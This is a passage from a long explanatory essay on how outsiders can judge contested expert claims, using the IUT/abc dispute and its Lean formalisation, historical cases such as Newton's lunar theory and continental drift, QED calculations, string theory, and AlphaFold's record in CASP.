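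The group spent five meetings between February 2025 and February 2026 trying to state the step precisely enough for Lean. By the last one, in San Diego, it had narrowed the difficulty to a single claim, which it calls the "wall". The theory places *q* on a scale of volumes in two ways, one direct and one through the algorithm, and the second depends on choices that the indeterminacies leave open. The claim is that the two placements agree for at least one suitable choice. Project LANA believes that Corollary 3.12 and the abc conjecture would follow from this claim. The group does not think the claim is obviously false, but has no proof of it.

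Translating the argument for Lean also exposed a vague word. Mochizuki says that the object his algorithm starts from is "linked" to an object that appears while the algorithm runs. But any two objects of this type can be matched with each other, so saying that these two are linked adds nothing. Similarly, you can't tell whether a pound coin from a cashier is the one you handed over, since every pound coin looks the same. Lean would require a definition specifying which matching is meant.

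In its interim report of July 2026, Project LANA accepts part of each side's case. It agrees with Scholze and Stix that the two routes round their loop give different results, and that correcting for this would ruin the inequality. But it also accepts Mochizuki's point that his argument need not go round the loop, so the mismatch is not enough to refute him. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the group is still suspending judgement on whether IUT proves the conjecture. It has not decided whether the obstacle it has met is a gap in the proof or in its own understanding.

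Mochizuki and his colleagues in Kyoto have a separate Lean project, which he divides into five stages:

1. deriving Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11;
2. proving Theorem 3.11, taking the first two papers for granted;
3. formalising those two papers, taking earlier research for granted;
4. formalising the earlier research, from 1995 to 2015;
5. checking the numerical estimates.

In April 2026 they were early in the first stage. Mochizuki says that their "skeletal" code already records the logic of the final part of the proof in a way that nobody can deny, but that it is not yet detailed enough to release to the public. The code builds on an outline by Topaz, a member of Project LANA. The project replies that the code still contains many black boxes, or things it takes for granted, and does not get past the wall. Lean will accept a proof that the inequality holds *if* the two ways of placing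 *q* agree, but such a proof does not show that they agree. Outsiders also have little code to examine. Project LANA refers to Lean code released on 17 July in one passage of its report, but says in another that it decided not to publish the code.

Mochizuki sees a limit to what Lean can do for him. Suppose many people believed Pythagoras's theorem to be *x*² · *y*² = *z*² instead of *x*² + *y*² = *z*². They could disprove their version in Lean and announce that Pythagoras was wrong. He thinks Scholze and Stix have refuted a version of IUT equally unlike the original. This is the problem of faithful statements again, and it applies to Mochizuki's definitions as well as theirs.

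A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would avoid the problem, because the conjecture takes only a few lines to state, and a reader could check those lines without knowing what a Hodge theater is. The proof would settle whether the conjecture is true. But if it used a different method from IUT, it would not show that Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. Years of failure to formalise IUT would not prove that its argument is wrong, either.

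### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig showed how a person can have good reasons for a belief by trusting an expert. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman took up a harder case in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), in which a novice must choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

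**Arguments.** Goldman does not expect novices to follow the arguments, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. This favours Mochizuki, who has replied repeatedly and at length and says that Scholze and Stix stopped responding. But they may have stopped because they had already said what they think, and a long reply need not contain the missing step. Project LANA provides more informative evidence, since it kept asking Mochizuki questions, discussed his answers with him, and still could not prove the step.

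A novice who only wants to know whether mathematicians have a proof of the abc conjecture also doesn't need to decide whether Scholze and Stix are right about why the argument fails. A group of able and willing readers, including one of Mochizuki's collaborators, could not supply the step, which is a good reason to treat the conjecture as unproved for now.

**Agreement by other experts.** Mochizuki says that mathematicians have verified IUT "countless times", while Spektrum reports that most of the field rejects it. Goldman warns against just counting supporters, because an extra supporter adds evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Suppose, for illustration, that an independent expert endorses 90 per cent of sound proofs and 30 per cent of flawed ones. Each endorsement then triples the odds that the proof is sound, and three independent endorsements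 multiply them by 27. Disciples who endorse whatever their teacher writes do not change the odds, however many of them there are.

Much of the agreement on both sides may not be independent. Several of the theory's best-known defenders work with Mochizuki or learned it from him, and people who give up on the papers never join the group that claims to understand them. Many sceptics have not read the papers and rely on Scholze and Stix. The members of Project LANA, however, studied the argument themselves. Many of them think the original paper contains no proof that could be formalised, but they could not all agree on this.

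**Appraisals by meta-experts.** Goldman's meta-experts are people who judge other people's expertise, and he counts degrees, posts and prizes as records of their judgements. These credentials do little to separate the two sides here. Mochizuki entered Princeton at 16 and became a full professor at 32. Scholze won a Fields Medal, and Stix specialises in anabelian geometry, the field from which IUT grew. Mochizuki complains that when he asks colleagues why they accept the objection, some say only that Scholze and Stix are "top mathematicians". He points out that Fermat was also a top mathematician, which does not show that he had a proof of his last theorem. But Mochizuki uses credentials in the same way when he dismisses Joshi's preprints partly because Joshi has not published in the relevant fields.

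The journal's referees are better witnesses than a prize committee, because they examined this proof. But an outsider cannot see how they dealt with the objection to Corollary 3.12. At the 2020 press conference, Masaki Kashiwara, who led the examining team, said the proof contained new notions and "it was hard to understand them".

**Interests and biases.** Mochizuki has spent much of his career on IUT, and his own institute's journal published it. Scholze and Stix had less to gain from raising a false objection, though they would now be embarrassed if it proved wrong. A novice might therefore give Mochizuki's word somewhat less weight, but an author's interest in a proof does not make any of its steps invalid.

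Money is harder to interpret as evidence. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential defect in IUT, and he has also helped fund Project LANA. The project's members have ties to both sides, since Hoshi also works on Mochizuki's Lean project and Commelin and Topaz formalised Scholze's theorem. A novice could worry about any one of these ties, but together they make the group more credible when it jointly states that it has no proof of the disputed step, because a member who favoured Mochizuki would have preferred to announce one.

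Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes check an expert's track record herself, because a claim that only experts can assess today may later become one that anyone can assess. His example is an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. Proofs rarely become checkable by novices in this way, so mathematicians' track records consist mostly of theorems that their colleagues have accepted. Mochizuki had a very good record by this measure, having proved a major conjecture in anabelian geometry in the 1990s, and Scholze's record is outstanding too. But both earned their reputations with arguments that other specialists could follow, so those reputations are a weaker guide to an argument that hardly anyone can follow.

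### Atiyah and the Riemann hypothesis

On 24 September 2018, six months after the meetings in Kyoto, Michael Atiyah told a packed hall in Heidelberg that he had a simple proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He was 89 and one of the most admired mathematicians alive, with a Fields Medal and an Abel Prize. A novice who judged him by his prizes and past work would have had to take him very seriously.

Within days, experts had little doubt that Atiyah had no proof. His paper was about five pages long and depended on a function he called the Todd function, which he had introduced in another paper about a physical constant. Readers could not find a definition that would give the function the properties he needed. The mathematical physicist John Baez told *Science* that the paper made one impressive claim after another without arguments to connect them. Atiyah died the following January without having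 convinced the experts.

His recent record would have been a better guide than his lifetime's work. In 2016 he released a proof about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere that experts did not accept. The next year he said he had reduced the 255-page proof of Feit and Thompson's theorem to 12 pages, but the specialists he sent it to were sceptical or did not reply. These failures were public, but a novice would have had to look for them, whereas news reports mentioned his medals.

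Agreement among experts was also stronger evidence in Atiyah's case than in Mochizuki's. Dozens of people could read Atiyah's five pages in an afternoon and independently reach the same verdict, without waiting for a famous colleague's opinion. They admired Atiyah, and few of them had anything to gain by embarrassing him.

The Lean community certified Alpöge's proof in November 2026, which is strong evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, though the Clay Institute does not yet consider the question settled. Anyone who believed the hypothesis in 2018 because of Atiyah's announcement was therefore probably right, but for a bad reason. The abc conjecture may also be true, even if nobody ever proves the disputed step.

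## Gravity, continental drift, quantum electrodynamics and string theory: what history shows about testing hard theories

Unlike an astronomer's theory, Mochizuki's proof makes no predictions that a novice could check. Correct predictions have led many people to accept scientific theories they could not follow. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity is the most famous case, although for about eighteen months in the 1740s some of the best mathematicians in Europe thought one of its predictions had failed.

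### Newton and the Moon

In his *Principia* (1687), Newton argued that any two bodies attract each other, with a force that falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Few readers could follow the mathematics. According to Nauenberg's *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (2015), the philosopher John Locke asked the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens whether Newton's propositions were valid, and Huygens assured him that they were. But Huygens did not accept that all matter attracts all other matter, so his assurance about the mathematics did not establish that Newton's theory of gravity was correct.

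Newton's theory implied that the Earth's rotation makes it bulge at the equator by 17 miles, and Huygens's implied a bulge of about 7. The astronomers Gian Domenico and Jacques Cassini had measurements suggesting that the Earth was instead stretched towards the poles. In 1736 a French expedition went to Lapland to measure the length of a degree of latitude there, and its results showed that the Cassinis' measurements were faulty. The true bulge is 13 miles. Newton's figure was too high because he treated the Earth as equally dense throughout.

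The Moon was a harder problem. The Sun's pull makes the apogee of its roughly elliptical orbit, the point farthest from the Earth, move round the sky once in a little under nine years. Newton's published calculation gave about half the observed speed, and in the 1740s Leonhard Euler, Alexis-Claude Clairaut and Jean le Rond d'Alembert got much the same answer. Clairaut's figure for the circuit was about 19 years. In 1747 he told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that Newton's law was wrong, and proposed an extra force that weakens with the fourth power of the distance. Euler also thought the law needed changing. D'Alembert kept Newton's law and suspected a second force, perhaps magnetism, according to *A Cassini pamphlet against Delambre on lunar libration and other issues* (2025).

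In fact all three had left out terms that looked too small to matter. In modern notation, the fraction of a full circle that the apogee moves each month is a sum of terms built from *m*, the length of the month divided by the length of the year, which is about 0.075. The first term, ¾*m*², comes to 1.5 degrees a month. Although *m*³ is much smaller than *m*², the next term multiplies it by 225/32, or about 7, and so adds another 1.1 degrees. Later terms bring the total close to the observed 3.0 degrees.

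Clairaut found his mistake by working out the terms he had neglected. Sterman's *Perturbative Quantum Field Theory* dates Clairaut's retraction to May 1749. *Clairaut, Euler and the figure of the Earth* (2022) records that Euler then suggested the Moon's motion as the subject for a St Petersburg Academy prize, which Clairaut won in 1751. Euler wrote to him that only this discovery had made the inverse-square law "solidly established". Three mathematicians had agreed that the theory failed, but they had all made the same kind of approximation, so their agreement was little stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

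Euler concluded that if a calculation of the motions of Jupiter and Saturn disagreed with observation, one would always be justified in doubting the calculation and not the theory. This was good advice for about a century. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed from prediction, turning faster than Newton's theory allows by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Astronomers searched for another unseen planet and found none. Recalculation had removed the Moon's discrepancy, but no recalculation removed Mercury's, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained it with a new theory of gravity.

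### The comet of 1759

Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 followed similar paths. He concluded that they were one comet and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. Many people doubted this. The intervals between the appearances differed by more than a year, and by 1717 Halley himself was hedging, according to a history published by the National Academies.

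Clairaut set out to improve the prediction with the astronomer Joseph Lalande and the mathematician Nicole-Reine Lepaute. They spent six months calculating how Jupiter and Saturn would pull on the comet throughout its orbit, and found that this orbit would take 618 days longer than the last. On 14 November 1758 Clairaut announced that the comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April. (MacTutor gives 15 April; the Victorian historian Whewell gives 13 April.) He warned that the small quantities he had neglected could shift the date by a month. Johann Palitzsch, a farmer near Dresden, saw the comet on Christmas Day, and it passed closest to the Sun on 13 March 1759.

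People who could read neither Newton nor Clairaut could compare the predicted and actual dates. To judge how impressive the match was, they also needed to know how close a guess without the theory would have come. Anyone who assumed that the comet would take as long as last time would have expected it in August 1757, about 19 months too early. Clairaut's error of a month is only 0.1 per cent of the comet's 76-year circuit, but 5 per cent of the 618 days that his calculation added. The second figure is fairer, because the rest of the prediction came from Halley's list of dates.

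These people still depended on astronomers to tell them that the comet was Halley's. Bright comets are not especially rare, and only measurements of this one's path could identify it. Its return supported the law of gravity but did not explain what causes gravity. Newton had left that question open, and thought it absurd that lifeless matter could act on other matter across empty space with nothing in between.

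### Why a false theory can predict well

In the second century AD, the astronomer Ptolemy described a universe with the Earth at rest near its centre. In his system, each planet moves round a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves round a much larger circle. Astronomers used this system for about 1,400 years, and it usually predicted a planet's position to within a degree or two.

Ptolemy's model worked because its epicycles stood in for real motions. The path of Mars across our sky combines Mars's motion with the Earth's, and Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars reproduces the Earth's part. He gave the epicycle a radius of 39.5 units and the large circle a radius of 60, a ratio of 0.658. The Earth's average distance from the Sun is 0.656 times that of Mars, so Ptolemy had measured the relative size of the two orbits very accurately while misunderstanding what the ratio was.

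Ptolemy's theory of the Moon contains a plainer mistake. It predicts the Moon's direction quite well but makes its distance vary almost twofold, so a half moon should sometimes look nearly twice as wide as a full moon. Anyone can see that it never does. Someone who had tested only the predicted directions might have trusted the distances too, but the theory's success with directions gave little support to its distances.

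In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made the best-known case for inferring a theory's truth from its success. If the theories of mature sciences were not at least roughly true, he argued, their success would be a miracle. Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of successful theories that scientists now think are false. One is the theory that light consists of waves in the ether, a substance supposed to fill all space. Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory for a prize in 1818. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, showed that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow, and thought this absurd. François Arago tried the experiment and saw the spot, but physicists later gave up the ether.

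Defenders of the no-miracles argument answer that this prediction did not depend on the ether. Fresnel derived the pattern of light from a rule for adding waves that physicists still use. This seems right about Fresnel, but it is much easier to say with hindsight, because in 1818 most people would have thought that waves needed something to travel in. Someone who could not follow Fresnel had good reason to expect his theory to predict the results of more experiments with light, and less reason to believe its account of what light was made of.

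Ptolemy's successes are less surprising than Fresnel's, because Ptolemy had adjusted his circles to fit earlier observations of the same planets, while nobody had adjusted Fresnel's theory to produce the bright spot. The same difference helped settle a long argument among geologists.

### Continental drift

Geologists could easily follow Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, but most rejected it for half a century. In 1912 Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and similar rock formations lie on both sides of the Atlantic. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum across an ocean, occur only in southern Africa and South America. Ancient glaciers also left marks on rocks in parts of India that are now tropical.

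Some of the objections to continental drift were sound. Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the pull of the Sun and Moon moved the continents. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak, and argued that the ocean floor was too strong for continents to plough through. Wegener also relied on measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by about 30 metres a year. The true speed is about two centimetres a year, so his critics were right to distrust the measurements.

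Other objections were weaker. Jeffreys said that the Atlantic coastlines did not match. In 1965 Edward Bullard and his colleagues used a computer to fit together the underwater edges of the continents, and found that they match closely. Many of Wegener's opponents demanded a mechanism for drift, yet explained the fossils by supposing that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and then sunk. Wegener replied, correctly, that this was impossible because continental rock is too light to sink into the denser rock beneath.

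Wegener's critics went too far when they concluded that the continents had not moved just because the forces he proposed could not move them. Newton had offered no cause of gravity, and astronomers still accepted his law. An outsider in 1930 had good reason to side with most geologists, but would have been wrong. A more careful outsider might have asked them whether they had evidence against the movement itself or only against Wegener's explanation of it.

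The evidence that changed most minds came from the sea floor, which geologists in Wegener's time could barely study. In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess suggested that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads out on both sides. The continents move with it, so they do not have to plough through anything. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge, and independently the Canadian Lawrence Morley, saw how to test Hess's idea. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, and molten rock records the field's direction as it cools. If Hess was right, the sea floor should be magnetised in stripes parallel to the ridge, with the same pattern on each side.

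The widths of the stripes should also match the dates of the reversals, which other scientists were working out from lava on land. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago. If the sea floor moves away from the ridge at two centimetres a year on each side, the first stripe should end about 16 kilometres out. In 1966 researchers at Columbia University analysed magnetic readings that the ship *Eltanin* took across a ridge in the South Pacific. The pattern was almost perfectly symmetrical and matched the dates from land. A person with no training in geology could lay a reversed copy of the graph over the original and see the symmetry.

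A second, sharper test came from the ocean ridges, many of which are broken into offset segments, as if the rock had slid sideways along the breaks. In 1965 J. Tuzo Wilson pointed out that if the sea floor is spreading from each segment, the rock between them must be sliding opposite to the direction the offset suggests. Lynn Sykes checked earthquake records from these breaks and found that the rock was moving in the direction Wilson had predicted. Because the two explanations implied opposite directions, neither side could adjust its theory to fit both. By the end of the decade most geologists accepted that the continents move, although they still disagreed about the forces responsible.

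### The electron's magnetism, calculated twice

Quantum electrodynamics (QED) is the theory of how light interacts with electrically charged particles. Its most famous prediction requires a calculation that no person could do by hand. An electron acts as a tiny magnet, and in suitable units the simplest quantum theory gives its strength as exactly 2. The real value is slightly higher. Physicists call half the excess the anomalous magnetic moment and have measured it as 0.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits.

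In QED, most of this number comes from a sum

*C*₁*x* + *C*₂*x*² + *C*₃*x*³ + *C*₄*x*⁴ + *C*₅*x*⁵ + …

where *x* is about 0.00232 and depends on the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. Julian Schwinger found in 1948 that *C*₁ is ½, which already gives 0.00116. The later coefficients require more and more diagrams. Each diagram represents one way in which the electron can emit and reabsorb particles of light, and a calculation goes with it. *C*₅, the "tenth-order" term (physicists count powers of the electron's charge), requires 12,672 of them.

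A measurement can seem to confirm a mistaken calculation. In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll gave *C*₂ as −2.973, which made the predicted total 0.001145. An experiment in 1952 gave 0.001146, with an uncertainty of 0.000012. In 1957 André Petermann and Charles Sommerfield independently showed that *C*₂ is −0.328, which makes the correct total 0.001160. The 1952 experiment was not precise enough to reveal the error.

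Tatsumi Aoyama, Masashi Hayakawa, Toichiro Kinoshita and Makiko Nio published the first complete value of *C*₅ in 2012. By 2019 their figure was 6.737, with an uncertainty of 0.159. Volkov's *Calculation of the total 10-th order QED contribution* (2024), the first independent check of the whole coefficient, gave 5.891, with an uncertainty of 0.061. If chance were the only source of error, a gap this large would occur less than once in a million times. The two calculations agreed on the 6,318 diagrams in which particles form closed loops, so the discrepancy came from the other 6,354.

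Sergey Volkov had already calculated those diagrams in 2019. He recalculated them with a different method and two random-number generators, and the new result matched the old one. The match made a mistake on his side less likely but could not show where the other team had gone wrong.

Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment*, looked for the source of the disagreement by comparing their results with Volkov's for each of the 389 groups into which they had sorted the diagrams. The two methods remove infinite quantities at different stages, so their values for a group can differ even when both are correct. The team therefore calculated how much the values for each group should differ because of the methods alone. For the first group, their value was −0.161 and Volkov's was 0.581, a difference of −0.742. The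 expected difference was −0.739, so the two agreed well within the margin of error. They found no clear disagreement in any group, so both sides had apparently set up the problem correctly.

The fault was in the arithmetic. Each group's value is an average over a space with about a dozen dimensions, which a computer estimates by sampling billions of random points. In 98 groups with a common structure, the team's estimates tended to be very slightly higher than Volkov's. The team recalculated these groups with many more points, using about 32 million hours of processor time. Random errors should have sent about half of the values up and half down, but 85 of the 98 fell. Each change was so small that someone checking that group alone would have passed the original value, but together the changes lowered the total for the disputed diagrams by 0.80. The new total is 6.800, compared with Volkov's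 6.828.

Experiments could not have shown which team was right. The fifth power of *x* is so small that the disagreement about *C*₅ changed the predicted magnetism by only about 0.00000000000006, less than half the uncertainty of the measurement. The prediction also depends on the fine-structure constant, which has to be measured separately. The two most precise measurements, made with caesium atoms in 2018 and rubidium atoms in 2020, give conflicting values. By Volkov's figures, the gap between the resulting predictions is more than twenty times as large as the effect of the dispute over *C*₅. His value moved the theory slightly closer to the caesium result and slightly further from the rubidium one, so each team could have pointed to an experiment in its favour.

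With either measurement of the constant, theory and experiment agree to about one part in a billion. This agreement is excellent evidence for QED, even for people who have never seen the diagrams, but it could have revealed a mistake in *C*₅ only if the mistake had been many times larger than the team's. The error was found because someone else had done the whole calculation in a different way.

### String theory without experiments

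String theorists have calculated a great deal but have no measurement like the electron's magnetism to test their theory against. They propose that all particles are tiny vibrating strings, and that space has six extra dimensions curled up too small to see. The theory would unite gravity with the other forces. According to *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* (Wolchover, 2026), the strings are probably too small ever to detect. Physicists also know of at least 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to curl up the extra dimensions, each giving a universe with different properties, so an observation that conflicts with one version of the theory may fit another.

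Richard Dawid, a philosopher and former physicist, argued in his book *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that physicists can still have good reasons to trust the theory. He calls this non-empirical confirmation. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) gives concise versions of his three arguments, which apply to string theory as follows:

- Physicists have looked for another theory that does the same job and have not found one, which suggests that few or none exist.
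- The theory has explained things that it was not designed to explain. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted the possible arrangements inside a model black hole, and got the same formula for its entropy (roughly, its disorder) that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had found by other means in the 1970s.
- Physicists trusted earlier theories in the same research tradition for similar reasons, and those theories later passed experimental tests. The Standard Model of particle physics is Dawid's main example.

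How much the first argument should persuade someone depends on what she already believed. If a long, fruitless search for rivals is five times as likely when no rival exists as when one does, a person who started out 50 per cent confident that there is no rival should become 83 per cent confident, while a person who started at 1 per cent should rise only to about 5 per cent. Dawid replied in 2020 that the starting beliefs his argument needs are plausible in a successful research field, according to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023). But critics doubt whether a field without experimental results should count as successful.

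Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival theory of quantum gravity, disputes even the claim that string theory has no alternatives. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) he points out that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, and that those assumptions may be wrong. The third argument also has a weakness. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) notes that Einstein was testing general relativity against the motion of Mercury while he was still developing it, so he did not have to rely on its lack of rivals. The record also includes failures. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to find the extra particles that the theory of supersymmetry requires, partly because the theory was elegant and solved several problems at once, but the collider has not found any.

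George Ellis and Joseph Silk made a broader objection in their 2014 *Nature* article "Defend the Integrity of Physics". They asked what observation would persuade supporters of such a theory to give it up, and said that if there is none, the theory is not scientific. They feared that relaxing this standard would damage public trust in science. Outsiders would do well to ask the same question. But a theory that nobody can test now may still be true, and Dawid is right that physicists must decide which untested theories deserve years of work. His arguments are better suited to that decision than to persuading the public that string theory describes the world.

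Recent work has made the first argument more exact. In August 2025 Clifford Cheung and three collaborators showed that a central formula of string theory follows from a short list of assumptions about how particles scatter at very high energies. In January 2026 Henriette Elvang and two collaborators derived it from different assumptions, including a strong form of supersymmetry that physicists do not observe in nature. The second result is more striking because its assumptions were not already known features of strings. Peter Woit, who dismissed the first as "sophistry", called the second "not really surprising". Astrid Eichhorn, who studies a different approach to quantum gravity, told Wolchover that space may be so far from flat at these energies that the idea of particles scattering is meaningless. Cheung welcomes such objections because anyone who rejects his conclusion can see which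 assumption to dispute.

### Claims of evidence from dark energy

Since 2025 some physicists have said that astronomers already have evidence for string theory. The claims rest on data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a project in Arizona that maps millions of galaxies to trace how the universe has expanded. Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion speed up. In the standard model of cosmology its density never changes, but DESI's data suggest that it does. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) puts the preference for a changing density at about 3.1 standard deviations when the data are combined with observations of light left over from the early universe. If dark energy is constant, a result this extreme would occur by chance about once in 500 times.

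Live Science's *Scientists claim to find first observational evidence supporting string theory* describes a 2025 preprint that linked the result to the quantum nature of space-time. Vafa and his colleagues have a different model, in which one extra dimension is much larger than the others. *The Phenomenology of the Dark Dimension and Non-Supersymmetric Strings* (2026) explains that this dimension changes size over time, which alters the density of dark energy and the mass of dark matter particles. The model fits the DESI data with two adjustable numbers. It also removes an oddity in the usual analysis, in which dark energy seems at times to have become denser as space expanded. David Andriot, a French physicist, told Quanta Magazine (*A Dark Dimension Could Link Two of the Universe's Great Unknowns*, 2026) that the oddity is essentially a matter of bookkeeping, because cosmologists had attributed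 changes in dark matter to dark energy.

The DESI result may still be a fluke. A model with more adjustable numbers can fit almost any data better, as Ptolemy's epicycles show, so statisticians penalise models for the extra numbers. In *Early against Late* (2026), changing dark energy is no longer preferred after this penalty, although it remains a serious competitor. Even if dark energy does change, that would not show that strings exist. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* argues that measurements of the universe's expansion alone could never show which physical process is responsible. The physicist Green, quoted in Scientific American's *Latest Dark Energy Study Suggests the Universe Is Even Weirder*, prefers an explanation in which dark matter decays.

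Before DESI released its data, Vafa and others had suggested that dark matter might fade, so they deserve some credit for the idea. But they chose the model's two numbers to fit the observations. Wilson's prediction about the sea floor was convincing because the rival explanation implied the opposite, and string theorists have yet to find a dark energy measurement for which rival explanations imply the opposite of theirs. Woit, who has followed publicity of this kind for more than twenty years, calls much of it "ridiculous hype" in *This Week's Hype*.

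Other groups are trying to make string theory easier to test. King's College London's *String theory finally testable with power of AI* (2026) announces a way to use a hypothetical dark matter particle to test for extra dimensions. "Testable" in the headline means that a test is possible, not that string theory has passed one.

Jonathan Heckman, Rebecca Hicks and their collaborators have answered Ellis and Silk's question more directly. They looked for something that string theory cannot produce and identified an exotic particle that the Large Hadron Collider might detect. If it turned up, Heckman told Penn Today, string theory would be "in enormous trouble". Not finding it would give string theory very little support, because the Standard Model has no such particle either.

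## AlphaFold and AI weather models: trusting predictions without a theory

Experiments have confirmed the predictions of AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, for thousands of proteins, but nobody has found in it a theory of why proteins take the shapes they do. String theorists, by contrast, have a detailed theory that no experiment has confirmed. Biologists trust AlphaFold's new predictions because earlier ones came true, and weather forecasters now rely on AI models for much the same reason. Both groups need to know which new cases are similar enough to the earlier ones to justify that trust.

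### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 main kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains that myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, has a pocket holding a molecule whose iron picks up oxygen and later releases it. In the early 1960s, Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded enzyme can fold back into its working shape by itself. This suggested that the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is enough to determine the shape. Predicting the shape from the sequence is the best-known part of the protein-folding problem.

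Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 100,000 different proteins have known shapes, out of billions with known sequences. In principle, researchers could calculate the shape from the forces between atoms, but this takes too much computing for most proteins. By about 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, they had begun to use evidence from evolution instead. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together. For example, if a mutation replaces one with a larger one, a smaller neighbour may restore the fit. So if the 12th and 80th amino acids vary together across thousands of related proteins, they are probably in contact.

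AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, starts from a comparison of this kind. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises the entries until they could describe a real object. For example, if amino acid A is 5 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, then A can't be more than 10 units from C. The program then places the amino acids in space and refines the result by feeding it back through the network several times. The designers can explain this procedure, but what the network has learned about proteins is stored in tens of millions of numbers, which it adjusted while training on known protein shapes. Nobody can tell from these numbers why a particular protein folds as it does.

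### CASP: a test with hidden answers

Since 1994 researchers have tested such programs every two years in a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Experimenters who have just worked out a protein's shape, or soon will, give the organisers its sequence before publishing the shape. Competitors typically have three weeks to submit a prediction, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. The rules bar assessors from competing in the part they judge (CASP, 2026). Because the answers are not yet public, competitors cannot adjust their programs to fit them the way Ptolemy adjusted his circles.

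The main score measures how much of the predicted chain is in the right place. A computer lays the prediction over the experimental shape as closely as possible. It then finds what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their true positions, and averages the four percentages. If the percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 100, the score is 82.5.

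*Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that AlphaFold 2 averaged 88 on this scale over 96 targets in 2020. Jumper and colleagues measured the typical distance between predicted and true positions, leaving out the worst 5 per cent of each chain. AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best entry's was 2.8 ångströms.

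The results were so good that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated, *Science* reported. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, gave AlphaFold a protein whose shape his own laboratory had been trying to work out for ten years. Nobody knew the shape, so it could not have been leaked. With AlphaFold's prediction, his team made sense of its X-ray data in half an hour.

A later test was similar but larger. Experimenters often need a roughly correct model of a protein before they can interpret its X-ray pattern. *AlphaFold two years on* describes 215 proteins for which experimenters had needed extra measurements, probably because earlier models were not good enough. AlphaFold's predictions were good enough for 208 of them.

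### The record up to 2026

By the 2024 round, single proteins were close to a solved problem. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, say that for most of them, predictions already agree with experiments about as well as the experiments' own uncertainty allows. Other tasks went less well:

- For groups of proteins that fit together, the best predictions scored about 0.8 out of 1 for identifying which parts touch.
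- For antibodies attached to their targets, an unusually successful team still did poorly on three of eight.
- For RNA, a molecule related to DNA, almost all predictions were poor unless someone had already found the shape of a similar molecule.
- Of ten targets that switch between distinct shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes.
- Predictions of how strongly drug-like molecules bind had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the measurements, where 1 is perfect. Giving competitors the true shapes did not help.

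The 2026 round concentrated on these weak areas, and its results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had taken several first places, including one for antibody complexes. The news came from the supercomputer centre itself, and a ranking doesn't show how close the team's predictions came to the experimental shapes. In the same month, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins but were still weak at predicting a complete structure.

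### How far to trust a confidence score

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurately it has placed that amino acid relative to its neighbours. Jumper and colleagues compared these estimates with the true accuracy for 10,795 protein chains whose structures experimenters published after AlphaFold's training data ended. The estimates were accurate on average. On the line of best fit, a predicted score of 90 corresponds to a true score of about 88.6. But the correlation was 0.76, so the score explains about 58 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and individual chains can be much better or worse than predicted.

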